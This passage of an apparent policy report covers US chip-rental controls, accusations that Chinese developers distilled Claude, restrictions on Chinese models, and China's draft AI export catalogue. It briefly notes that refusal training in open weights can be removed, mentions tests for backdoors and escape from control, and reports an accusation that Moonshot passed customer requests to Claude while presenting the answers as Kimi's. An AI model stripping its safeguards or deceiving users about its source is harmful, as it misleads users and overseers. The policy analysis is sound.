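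750 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 × (3.15 × 10^7 seconds) ≈ 9 × 10^24 operations.

By the estimate C ≈ 6ND, this is enough to train a model with K3's 104 billion active parameters on about 15 trillion fragments of text, about as much text as Moonshot used for Kimi K2. A Chinese developer can still rent enough computing below the threshold to train a strong model. But the run would take a year, whereas Moonshot has been releasing a major model every six months. It would also leave no capacity on the cluster for experiments or customers. The threshold covers one data centre or several linked ones, so a developer could apparently rent more chips at unconnected sites. Those chips would help with experiments and serving customers, but much less with a single large training run.

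Enforcement depends largely on foreign data centres checking who their customers are. If a centre won't provide that information, Commerce presumes the supplier knows of a forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The licence requirement covers chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because Commerce sees a high risk of diversion in all five countries. US-headquartered companies that are exempt must report monthly.

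Most of the rule's effect is still to come. Some operators that already served Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, and Commerce will decide case by case, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). WilmerHale has raised doubts about the rule's legal basis, and a court could narrow it. Either way, the rule doesn't affect chips already in China or stop a company in Jakarta from running K3 on hardware it already has.

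### What Reuters' sources can establish

Reuters reported on 26 November that American measures were slowing two Chinese developers (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*). Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November but had not done so. One source attributed the delay partly to American companies' safeguards against distillation, and said the new chip rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Another source said Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to twelve or more if it lost all its overseas computing. The same source estimated that its next flagship, Kimi K4, could slip to around mid-2027.

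The missed November date is the best-supported of these claims, because two people confirmed the plan and anyone could see that the model had not appeared. The explanation for the delay comes from one person, who may know only part of a large project and may prefer to blame Washington for an engineering problem. The new rule can hardly explain a date missed in November, since it took effect only on the 19th and gave existing operators 90 days to obtain licences.

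The estimate for K4 is conditional on Moonshot losing all its overseas computing, which is the worst case, and it adds little to that assumption. Moonshot released K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026, so adding twelve months to K3's date gives the middle of 2027. The rule still allows rentals below the threshold, and Commerce may grant licences above it. But The Information reported that Moonshot had already dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in an Indonesian data centre, and the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to four Southeast Asian countries. Neither Moonshot nor Z.ai had replied to Reuters when it published.

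A company can also still release other models while its flagship is delayed. On 23 November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which it adapted from an existing 750-billion-parameter model. The company says design changes let GLM-5.4 match models about three or four times as large.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that he expects blocking distillation to hurt Chinese developers sooner than limits on computing will. Distillation helps with post-training, the later stage in which developers refine how a model does particular tasks. Limits on computing have more effect on pretraining, the long first stage that gives a new model its basic abilities. Chan expects the gap with American models to widen in the near term, but he also expects the Chinese industry to become less vulnerable to foreign restrictions over time.

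How long the gap lasts will depend on Huawei. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas Nvidia chips than other Chinese developers, while Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei. He thinks 2027 will be critical in showing whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance.

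### The dispute over copied outputs

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends a stronger model many questions, records the answers and any reasoning it can extract, and trains its own model to respond in the same way. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, and Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls the method legitimate. But Anthropic complains that Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to distill Claude, breaking the company's terms of service and its restrictions on where people may use the model.

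Anthropic made its first accusation of the year in February. In June it wrote to US senators about Alibaba (Constantin, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, 2026). In September it added more cases in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026). Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) includes its figures.

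| Anthropic's statement | Developers accused | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax | Over 16 million | About 24,000 |
| June 2026 | Alibaba | Nearly 29 million, April to June | About 25,000 |
| September 2026 | Alibaba | Over 151 million, May to July | Over 3,500 |
| September 2026 | DeepSeek | Over 12 million in 14 days of July | – |

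The two Alibaba figures cover overlapping months, so adding them could count some exchanges twice. The September report named seven Chinese developers in all, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). The report also accused Moonshot of secretly passing some Kimi customers' requests to Claude and presenting Claude's answers as Kimi's.

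These numbers come from Anthropic's own records, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. Anthropic says the accounts it linked to Alibaba all used the same prompt to extract Claude's reasoning. The shared prompt is good evidence that someone coordinated the accounts, but showing that Alibaba was responsible requires other evidence. The number of exchanges also doesn't measure how much a finished model gained from them. If each answer contained 1,000 fragments of text, 151 million answers would contain about 150 billion fragments, or 1% of what Moonshot used to pretrain K2. That much text could matter a great deal in post-training, but it could not replace pretraining.

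The US government's most specific accusation, that Moonshot distilled K3 from Anthropic's Fable 5, is also one of its weakest. *China urges US to stop threatening sanctions against Chinese AI companies* (Arain, 2026) reports that officials made it on 22 July and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then warned of sanctions. Moonshot denies the accusation. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, quoted in Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026), thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have influenced K3 much. Commerce's order supports his view, because it led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 on 12 June. Commerce had reversed the ban by 1 July, and K3 launched on 16 July. Moonshot could have added some Fable 5 answers late in training, or used earlier Claude models, but neither would make K3 a copy of Fable 5.

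A spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) replied on 27 July that the accusations had no factual or legal basis and ignored how close together the leading Chinese and American models had been released, according to *China slams US’ planned probe, sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The ministry accused Washington of double standards and "AI hegemony". It also said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *China accuses US AI firms of using its data*. The ministry said China would take "all necessary measures" to protect its interests.

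The argument resumed on September 8th, when the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency accused six companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. MOFCOM replied the next day that the agencies were intervening in ordinary business for the benefit of private companies, according to The National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). The ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies on these grounds, but also offered talks, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026).

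MOFCOM defends distillation as a common technique, and Anthropic doesn't dispute that, but they disagree about permission. An American company can generally distil a published Chinese model without opening a false account, so MOFCOM's counterclaim, even if true, doesn't answer the charge of fraud. But breaking a company's terms of service is not obviously a matter for national security agencies. *Regulate*, an essay in Just Security, argues that a company with an intellectual property complaint should take it to the International Trade Commission, which can exclude infringing products from the US market.

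Blocking distillation seems to have had some effect, since Reuters' sources said it had slowed both Z.ai and Moonshot. But one source said Moonshot had turned to models from Google and Meta, so the measure works only as well as the least careful American developer applies it. It also can't stop anyone from distilling an American open-weight model on their own machines, or remove what K3 has already learned.

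### Restrictions on using Chinese models

Washington has more direct power over Americans who use Chinese models than over the companies that build them. In 2025 officials considered four ways of using it, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI*:

- Commerce considered adding several Chinese AI developers to the Entity List.
- The National Security Agency and the White House's cyber office considered a public advisory on the threats from Chinese AI developers.
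- The White House considered an executive order that would let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches.
- Commerce circulated draft rules that would have used its powers over technology supply chains against Chinese open models.

Officials who worried about stifling innovation stopped all four. Axios attributes the first three to one unnamed source and the fourth to another, and neither the White House nor the Commerce Department responded to its questions. The account shows that people close to the administration remember these proposals, but it doesn't show how close any of them came to adoption.

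The four proposals would have had different effects. Axios reports that an Entity List entry would effectively have cut off American access, but Z.ai's models stayed available after Commerce listed the company, because a listing restricts what people may supply to it. An advisory would have discouraged cautious businesses without binding anyone. The hosting order would have had more effect on a model like K3, which few users can run themselves, but it would not have applied to foreign hosts. Supply-chain rules could have had the most effect inside the United States. None of the four would have deleted existing copies or affected a user in Brazil.

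K3 revived interest in restrictions in July 2026. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed-model companies of wanting the government to eliminate their open competitors. A letter urging the administration to preserve access to open-weight models had 179 corporate signatories, and OpenAI and Google later joined them. Anthropic didn't sign. It opposes a blanket ban but wants policies against distillation by companies based in authoritarian states that seek to overtake the US. The debate also involves commercial interests, since American businesses save money by using Chinese models and Anthropic loses customers to them.

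### The order against DeepSeek

The government did restrict its own use of products from one developer, DeepSeek. Civilian agencies must stop buying them and remove any they have. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin signed Exclusion and Removal Order 2026-01 on 24 July, according to IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026), though CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* dates the order to 26 June. The department published a notice of it in the Federal Register on 20 October.

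The order also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", according to the notice quoted in TechRadar's *DeepSeek AI tools banned from US government agency systems*. An agency may therefore have to remove an American company's software if that company built it on DeepSeek's weights. Agencies could request exceptions, and the secretary must review the order every year, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026). The Department of War and the Director of National Intelligence issued parallel orders with different scopes, as Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026) explains.

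Most of the reasons in the order concern DeepSeek's app and servers. The app collects personal information, and the company keeps data in China, where the government can demand access to it. An agency that ran downloaded weights on its own machines would not send DeepSeek any data. The order also says the models may contain malware or other weaknesses, but the research it cites found flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app.

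The order applies only to government systems, so private businesses and individuals can still use DeepSeek (The Korea Times, *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies*, 2026). The order names no other Chinese developer, so an agency could comply by replacing DeepSeek with K3, unless another rule stopped it.

### Market access in return for safety tests

Two essays published after K3's release propose making access to the US market conditional on testing, but they differ on what the tests should cover. The *Regulate* essay in Just Security proposes the same assessment for every sufficiently capable model, American or foreign, covering cyberattacks, biological weapons and escape from human control. A model that passed could enter the US market, and the regulator could withdraw it if later tests found a flaw. The testers might be private auditors supervised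 by CAISI, or an industry body like the one that regulates American stockbrokers. China already requires developers to pass a government review before offering a model to the public, although that review concerns political content.

In the Just Security essay, the former diplomat proposes adding tests for hidden backdoors and for agreement with a foreign adversary's ideology, and expects that no current Chinese model would come close to passing. The standards would be voluntary at first and then become conditions of government contracts. After that, Commerce could use its supply-chain powers to bar American companies from hosting particular models or sending requests to Chinese services. Commerce used the same powers against the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky in 2024 and against Chinese technology in connected cars in 2025.

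Testing for ideology makes the standard look like a disguised ban on Chinese models. Repeating Beijing's account of Tiananmen Square doesn't make a model better at attacking a hospital. But the essay does cite one link between politics and security, CrowdStrike's finding that prompts on subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party made DeepSeek-R1 up to 50% more likely to write code with severe vulnerabilities. A test could check for that fault without scoring the model's opinions.

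Open weights raise a harder problem, because the regulator must decide which version of the model to test. If testers leave its refusal training intact, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, they measure a safeguard that an attacker can remove. If they remove the refusals first, the result depends almost entirely on what the model can do, so any sufficiently capable open-weight model would fail, including an American one. Neither essay settles which version to test, and that choice determines whether the scheme improves safeguards or limits how capable an open model may be on the US market.

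Testing could still influence a developer before release, which the other restrictions on use hardly do. Moonshot's licence requires large hosting companies to sign a separate agreement with it, so Moonshot may well earn money when American companies serve K3. If those companies could host only tested models, Moonshot would have a reason to submit K4 before publishing its weights. Testers can also work quickly. The British and American institutes published their assessment of K3 four days before its weights came out. CAISI had tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, according to the former diplomat, but the results stayed inside the Commerce Department for months.

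If Moonshot decided the US market was not worth the trouble, it could publish K4 anyway. American hosts would have to refuse it, but everyone else could download it.

### Did the controls push Chinese companies towards open release?

Critics of acting alone argue that chip controls helped cause the open releases they are now expected to address. A company that is short of chips may be able to train a good model but not serve everyone who wants to use it. After launching K2 in 2025, Moonshot publicly admitted that its service was very slow. If Moonshot publishes the weights, other companies can serve the model on chips that Moonshot can't buy, and Mint gives this as one explanation for why Chinese companies are so committed to open release. By the same reasoning, the November rule could make open release more attractive, because it reduces the computing power that Chinese companies can rent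 abroad.

Jin and colleagues looked for statistical evidence of a wider shift towards openness. They examined activity on GitHub, the platform where programmers share code, around four US policy events: the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, the chip controls of October 2022 and October 2023, and the revision of December 2024. They counted "forks", copies of a project that other developers make to work on it.

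The number of forks might rise after an event for reasons unrelated to US policy, so the study uses a triple difference. For each group of projects it calculates Δ, the average number of weekly forks minus the average in the week before the event. It then compares China with the United States, and compares projects related to large language models (LLMs) with other projects:

(Δ China, LLM − Δ US, LLM) − (Δ China, other − Δ US, other)

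Subtracting the American change removes trends that affected both countries equally, and subtracting the result for other projects removes a general rise in Chinese activity on GitHub. Any remaining difference is specific to Chinese interest in language models.

Across the four events, forks of LLM projects rose by 0.143 per project per week in the Chinese group and by 0.012 in the American group. The Chinese increase is one extra fork per project every seven weeks. The gap between the two groups, 0.131, is a double difference, which doesn't subtract the change in other projects. The study presents the triple difference, which does, only as a graph. It describes the results as "consistent with" a response to US policy, which is a fair description of what the design can show.

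The method for assigning activity to countries is crude. The study counts forks made in hour 17 of the day or earlier as Chinese and later ones as American. GitHub records events in Universal Time, so if the study used those hours unchanged, its "Chinese" period lasts eighteen hours and includes the European working day and the American morning.

Other events could also explain the rise. DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024, less than four weeks after the last policy event and within the study's five-week period. A major Chinese release would increase Chinese interest in language models in particular, and the triple difference would not remove that effect. The CHIPS Act is also an odd choice, because it mainly subsidised American chipmaking.

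The study also found that, after the 2022 controls, Chinese research shifted towards methods that save computing. It measured this by tracking the number of Chinese contributions minus the number of American ones. But Chinese AI research was growing quickly overall, so the difference could rise even if the share of papers about efficiency stayed the same.

Most importantly, a fork is a decision by someone who uses or modifies a published project, so Jin and colleagues do not measure whether US controls led Moonshot or DeepSeek to publish weights they would otherwise have kept private. They also show that Chinese government plans encouraged open-source development before October 2022, so the controls cannot have started the policy, though they may have strengthened it.

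Evidence on the companies' own decisions is more limited. Alibaba, which has a large cloud business and can serve many customers itself, kept Qwen3-Max closed, while DeepSeek and Moonshot published their flagship models. This fits the idea that companies short of computing power gain more from open release. But Alibaba's cloud business would have given it a reason to keep its best model closed even if chips had been plentiful.

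## Beijing's case: open release as policy, with limits of its own

Chinese government plans encouraged open-source development before the first American chip controls, and the chip shortage has since given Beijing more reasons to continue. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) collects the reasons that Chinese scholars, officials and company founders give. The article appeared in a journal of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, but draws mostly on Chinese documents.

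### What Beijing gains from open models

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, reportedly told investors in May 2026 that China has only 5% as much computing power as the United States and is therefore two years behind. The four largest American technology companies spent at least $350 billion on AI in 2025, while their Chinese counterparts spent under $40 billion. Testers find that the best Chinese models trail by only four to eight months, so Liang's estimate probably describes the industry's capacity rather than the quality of its best model.

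China can't match American spending on hardware, but if its companies publish their models, developers around the world will improve them for free. Zheng Xiaolong of the Chinese Academy of Sciences presents this as a Chinese path to technological independence, in which the government creates the conditions and an open-source community connects the country to innovation elsewhere. Jin and colleagues' comparison of derived models gives this argument some support, though less for models as large as K3.

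Open weights also help Chinese chipmakers, which can adapt their hardware and software to a published model without asking its developer. Liang says Chinese products are quickly eroding the advantage Nvidia gets from CUDA, the software that most AI developers use to program its chips. He also says it takes four Huawei chips to match one of Nvidia's, and that Chinese factories can't make enough Huawei chips.

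Another argument for open weights is that they give a government more control over the models it uses. Zhang Huibin, a law professor in Chongqing, and co-author Xu Lei point out that a ministry using a foreign closed model sends its data abroad, cannot inspect the system and may lose the service at any time. A Chinese closed model solves the first two problems, but its developer could still cut the ministry off. If the ministry has the weights, it can run the model offline and train it further on classified data. Gu Lingyun of Peking University calls open weights "digital infrastructure carrying implications for sovereignty". The risk of losing service is real, since Anthropic withdrew two models from every customer in June because of an order from the US Commerce Department.

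These arguments explain why Chinese ministries and chipmakers such as Huawei should have K3's weights, but Moonshot could share the weights with them privately. The case for publishing the weights to the world depends more on help from foreign developers and on China's influence abroad.

Xi Jinping spoke in July 2026 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where 29 countries founded the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). According to Cheung and Wang, he promised to close what Beijing calls the "intelligence gap" facing developing countries. The state planning agency published an eight-point plan with the same aim. Much of the help offered is access to models, which these countries already have. Developers have made more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, and Singapore's national AI programme built a recent model on Qwen.

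Zhang openly argues that China benefits in return, because countries that take Chinese models will naturally accept the technical standards and norms that come with them. He calls this "using technology to carry rules". The approach may not work with open weights, because a developer in Nairobi who downloads Qwen can retrain it, ignore Chinese standards, and replace it next year with an American model.

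Chinese companies have their own reasons for releasing open models. Li Zixuan, a product director at Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), says its flagship model was closed in 2024 and that DeepSeek's success with R1 changed the leadership's mind. Publishing a model made a company famous, and it could then earn money from its own hosted service. He adds that a Chinese company has to be open to enter the American market because "people just don't accept your API", the paid service through which other companies' software would use its models. But ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed. According to Chinese media, in January Alibaba's engineers wanted to publish all their weights, while its managers cared more about revenue from paid access.

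### Why the risks have not changed the policy

Chinese experts know that nobody can recall published weights. Gu raised the problem in May at a meeting held by the intellectual property court of China's Supreme People's Court. After K3's launch, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser now at OpenAI, wrote that he was surprised Beijing still let a company publish such a capable model. Moonshot uploaded the weights ten days later, a day ahead of schedule.

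A senior engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that publishing the largest models changes little for China's security. He said that few people have enough computing power to run them on a threatening scale, and that the United States, which has enough, already has stronger models. This argument is reasonable for threats from other governments but weaker for criminals, who can rent computing power cheaply by the hour.

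China's main rules on generative AI apply to services, not model files. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, brought them into force in August 2023. A company that offers a generative model to the public in mainland China is responsible for the model's output. If the service could shape public opinion, the company must also pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the regulator. Technical guidance from 2024 sets the pass marks, including a requirement that the model refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer.

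The rules exempt companies that develop a model without offering it to the public in China, so publishing weights on a foreign website doesn't by itself require a review. Moonshot needs approval for its Kimi service in China, and another company that builds a public Chinese service on K3 is responsible for that service. The regulator's tests measure refusals, but anyone with the weights can train those away, so a model that passed in Beijing could still help an attacker in another country.

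The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 deals with this problem more directly. China's national cybersecurity standards committee published it in September 2025 under the internet regulator's guidance. It warns that flaws in an open base model can spread to models built on it, and that criminals can retrain open models for their own purposes. It also makes preventing loss of control one of its principles. But the framework is guidance and doesn't require developers to get a permit.

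### Proposals for tiers and a list of banned releases

Several Chinese legal scholars want the rules to distinguish models that anyone may publish from those that need review. At the court's meeting in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed dividing open-source technology by sensitivity. Developers of basic, general-purpose technology would only have to file it with a regulator. Frontier technology would need a security assessment and face real export controls. Technology that bears on national security would stay closed or be shared only within a strictly controlled group.

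Huang Li, a researcher supported by a state social science fund, wants a "negative list" of models whose weights developers may not publish. It would cover models that could help someone work out how to make components of biological or chemical weapons, and models whose published parameters could be used to find weaknesses in computer systems. The weapons test could be fairly narrow, but the computer systems test would catch almost every strong model, because finding bugs is part of ordinary programming. Taken literally, this second test would have kept K3 and GLM-5.2 closed, so Beijing could not adopt it without giving up much of its policy of openness.

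Officials were also discussing limits before K3 came out. Cheung and Wang cite a Reuters report of 7 July that the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss restricting the most advanced models. Officials raised the idea of treating leaks or theft of AI technology as offences under the National Security Law. By late July, Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster, was explaining the reasoning behind tiered controls to a general audience.

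### Announcement 48: a draft and a duty already in force

On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on some AI models. Their notice, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), would add 40 technologies to a catalogue that China has kept since 2001, 23 of them in AI and the rest in biomedicine and solar power. Companies may not export prohibited technologies and need a licence to export restricted ones. Six of the AI entries are prohibitions and 17 are restrictions, according to JT&N's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by a Beijing law firm.

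None of these prohibitions or licence requirements was in force in early December. The ministries took comments until 15 November. On 1 December the Korean law firm Yulchon wrote in *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026) that the final scope was still to come. Two days later, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the catalogue as a proposal.

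But the notice also created a duty to register that took effect at once and lasts until the revised catalogue does. Before exporting any of the 40 technologies, a company must tell MOFCOM who will receive it, in which country, for what purpose and at what price. The duty applies when a company:

- transfers ownership of the technology abroad;
- licenses technology in China for use abroad;
- comes under the control of a foreign owner;
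- does anything else that MOFCOM later specifies.

JT&N stress that registration differs from licensing because MOFCOM collects information but does not decide whether the export may go ahead. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology, examined the draft for three days and found no earlier revision of the catalogue that included a registration duty.

The prohibitions cover AI that writes and disguises malicious code, if it meets certain thresholds and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. They also cover models trained on "core data", China's most sensitive legal category of information. Models trained on the broader category of "important data" would need a licence. JT&N describe an exception for models whose training data contains no more than 0.1% important data, if the developer meets several conditions, such as keeping the model from reproducing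 that data. If the ministry measures that share by volume, a model trained on as much text as Kimi K2 could include about 15.5 billion tokens of important data.

### Three tests for a restricted model

Most flagship models would come under the entry for the "core technology" of large models. A model falls under it if it meets any one of three tests:

- its training used at least 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP);
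- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the global top ten.

The entry covers a model's weights, important checkpoints (versions saved during training), source code, architecture, and methods for training it or making it run faster.

Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, meets the parameter test but not the computing test. ChinaTalk cites Epoch AI's estimate that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a fifth of the threshold. The results differ because K3 uses only 104 billion parameters on each fragment of text. If it used all 2.8 trillion, training it on the same text would take about 27 times as much computing. A Chinese developer with few chips can therefore build a model with a very large number of parameters using a modest amount of computing, which makes the parameter test more important in China than the computing threshold the United States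 once used.

Like all of DeepSeek's models, DeepSeek V4 Pro has fewer than 2 trillion parameters. It is also well below the computing threshold, but its ranking could still bring it under control. The draft accepts rankings by mainstream Chinese or foreign testing organisations and large industrial platforms, based on overall performance, specialised abilities, worldwide use, safety, training efficiency or other measures. If OpenRouter counts as a large platform, all seven Chinese open-weight models in its top ten for August could be restricted, whatever their size.

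Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a law firm's summary, says a model's ranking is judged at the time of export. If DeepSeek published a new model's weights on launch day, the model would not yet have a ranking, and by the time it did, the technology would already be public. Moonshot offered K3 as a service for eleven days before publishing its weights, and in that time K3 topped a leaderboard for web-page coding. A smaller model released in the same way could enter the top ten before its weights left China. The ranking test therefore burdens developers more if they delay publication, even though a delay gives outsiders time to look for dangers.

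**A DeepSeek successor with more than 2 trillion parameters** would meet the size test before anyone had ranked it. ChinaTalk expects the next models from DeepSeek and several other developers to cross that line. Z.ai's delayed GLM-5.5, with roughly 3 trillion, would do so too. Alibaba said in September that it planned models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Unless the ministry raises the threshold, it will soon apply to most Chinese flagships. (Developers could also design models to stay just below it.)

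### What counts as an export

A restricted model can reach foreign users in several ways, and the draft treats them differently. MOFCOM explained most of them in a Q&A, which the Chinese technology site IT之家 reprinted in *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). The ministry looks at whether restricted technology itself moves from China to another country.

| What the Chinese company does | Treatment once the draft takes effect |
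|---|---|
| Lets foreigners use the model through an app, a website or a paid connection | Not an export of the model |
| Puts a lightweight version on phones or computers | Not an export of the model |
| Runs the full model on its own cloud service abroad | An export, eligible for an automatic licence |
| Gives the weights to a foreign customer to run | An export that needs a licence |
| Publishes the weights for the first time | Apparently an export, eligible for an automatic licence |
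| Leaves weights online that are already public | Outside the controls |

JT&N warn that the ministry has not defined a "lightweight" version, so a company can't rely on the label. They also point out that delivering weights is still an export even if the company keeps the intellectual property, since the customer can then run the model independently.

These distinctions favour closed models in one respect, because a company in Shanghai can sell access to a restricted model worldwide without a licence as long as the weights stay in China. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, sees more difficulty for companies that work with global cloud providers. He thinks the new paperwork could delay or prevent those partnerships for the most capable open-weight models.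 For example, a developer might want to give its weights to foreign hosts a week before publishing them, so that users can run the model on the day of release. During that week the weights would not yet be public, and the hosts would be foreign customers.

### Whether a first release needs approval

The exclusion for public technology applies to anything that has already entered the public domain through open-source release, academic papers or other means. K3's weights qualify, and people abroad can keep using them. The entry would still cover Moonshot's training code and checkpoints, because they are unpublished.

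The draft does not directly address whether publishing a model that is still private counts as an export. The best evidence that it does is MOFCOM's explanation of how it will support open-source AI, which lists the open-sourcing of AI technology among the technology exports that will get automatic licences and similar help, so that companies can in most cases export as soon as they file. Publishing would not need a licence if it were not an export. Moonshot would therefore probably have to file before publishing a restricted K4, and the ministry would be expected to approve the release without a full review.

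*The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026), a defence of the draft in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, describes automatic licensing as "immediate approval upon filing". That would resemble the notification rule that the United States adopted for encryption code in 2000. But Akin says only that automatic licences "may be available", and JT&N advise companies not to treat them as an exemption before the final rules appear. Colville also finds their practical meaning unclear. The ministry has not said what a developer must submit, how long approval may take, or whether officials can refuse. Licences that are always issued the same day would barely limit developers, but if officials can hold an application for a month while they examine the model, Beijing would control the last point at which a release can be stopped.

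A model trained on core data is prohibited technology, and automatic licences apply only to restricted entries, so a developer could not use one to publish such a model. But Akin describes the exclusion for public technology as covering every AI entry, and the notice doesn't require the original publication to have been legal. If an employee leaked the model, he might be punished, but a Chinese company that later sent the same file to a customer abroad could argue that the technology was already public.

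Until the catalogue is final, developers also can't be sure whether they must register open-weight releases. JT&N give the licensing of model weights as an example of what companies must register, and open-weight models normally come with a licence that lets anyone use them. ChinaTalk notes that the registration form has a space for exports made without a contract, which may point to open-source release. But the form also has fields for a recipient, a destination and an expected price, which a company can't fill in for a file it offers free to everyone. MOFCOM expects exporters to decide for themselves whether they must register.

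The draft may speed up some releases. If a company publishes a model of more than 2 trillion parameters before the catalogue takes effect, the technology will already be public when the licence requirement starts, which ChinaTalk sees as an incentive to hurry. Registration might still apply, but it would not stop the company. Z.ai and Moonshot have the most obvious reason to rush, but Reuters' sources describe both as short of overseas computing.

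### Safety regulation or protection of an asset

MOFCOM presents the draft as a safety measure. According to Global Times, its spokesperson said that non-state actors could use some of the listed technologies to attack critical infrastructure, and that the controls would help keep AI under human control. The ministry also said China wanted to work with other countries on the risks of AI technology spreading and escaping control. The proposed prohibition on malicious code technology fits this explanation well. So do the controls on agents built for defence systems, though these may be meant as much to protect China's secrets as to improve safety.

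Other commentators see the draft as a way to protect a national asset. HK01's *中國禁止出口限制升級針對了誰？* (2026), a Hong Kong commentary that praises the draft, says China has moved from worrying that others would cut it off to guarding technologies in which it leads. It argues that the United States controls hardware and that China now has something of its own to bargain with. Beijing set a precedent in 2020, when it added algorithms to the catalogue after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the American business. This gave Beijing a say in any sale that included the algorithm.

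ChinaTalk judges that the rules on frontier models, chip design and computing clusters mainly protect intellectual property, while those on training data and cyberattacks mainly protect state security. It warns against separating the two purposes too sharply, because Xi said in 2020 that protecting intellectual property bears on national security.

The top-ten test is hard to explain as a safety measure. A model could come under export control because it was cheap to train, or because it ranked among the safest in the world. If ten better models appeared, the controls might no longer cover it, even though it could write malicious code as well as before. MOFCOM also promises to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced, as a government protecting a technological lead would. A safety regulator might also lift controls if defences had improved, but it would have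 to consider what the technology could still do.

ChinaTalk connects the rule on foreign control with Manus, a Chinese AI company that had moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy Manus in December 2025, but Chinese authorities forced the deal's reversal after a security review. Under the final catalogue, officials could use export law to stop a similar purchase. This would keep engineers' work and a company's private code under Chinese control, but it would do little about a dangerous model the company had already published.

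Neither concern about criminal use nor protection of intellectual property fully explains why the provision treats open release so lightly. A regulator worried about criminals would look harder at a file that anyone can download than at a sale to one hospital in Jakarta. A government guarding its intellectual property would not so easily let a company publish its most valuable file. The provision makes more sense as a continuation of existing policy, under which China gains from wide use of its models but does not let the means of making them leave the country.

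The two purposes should lead to different decisions when Moonshot or Z.ai files to publish its next flagship model. If safety matters most, officials will ask what the model can do once its refusals are removed, and delay or refuse a release that could help attack a company network. They would also have reason to narrow the automatic licence for the most capable models, much as Chen proposes. If Beijing is mainly protecting an asset, it will approve open releases quickly but examine transfers of training code and sales to foreign owners. Signs of bargaining would appear in the timing and destinations of licences, for example if approvals for American cloud companies slowed after Washington tightened its chip rules, or sped up during trade talks. MOFCOM already promises easier exports for cooperation among WAICO members, though it says the controls are not aimed at any particular country.

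## The case for technical talks without bargaining

If China adopts its draft export catalogue, Moonshot will probably have to file with MOFCOM before it publishes another model the size of K3. MOFCOM officials will then have to decide what they want to know about the model. American testers have experience with that question, and some analysts in Washington think the two governments should share what each has learned without negotiating over it.

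MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) state this position most fully in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. The Brookings Institution published the essay in July, two months after Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start a dialogue on AI.

### An exchange with nothing to trade

MacCarthy and Schonander want technical specialists from government agencies in both countries to meet often and explain how they find and reduce the risks of AI models. Each side would then decide for itself what to do. Neither would adopt a test or hold back a model because the other had promised to do the same. They call this "parallel" action, a term they take from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, another Washington research group.

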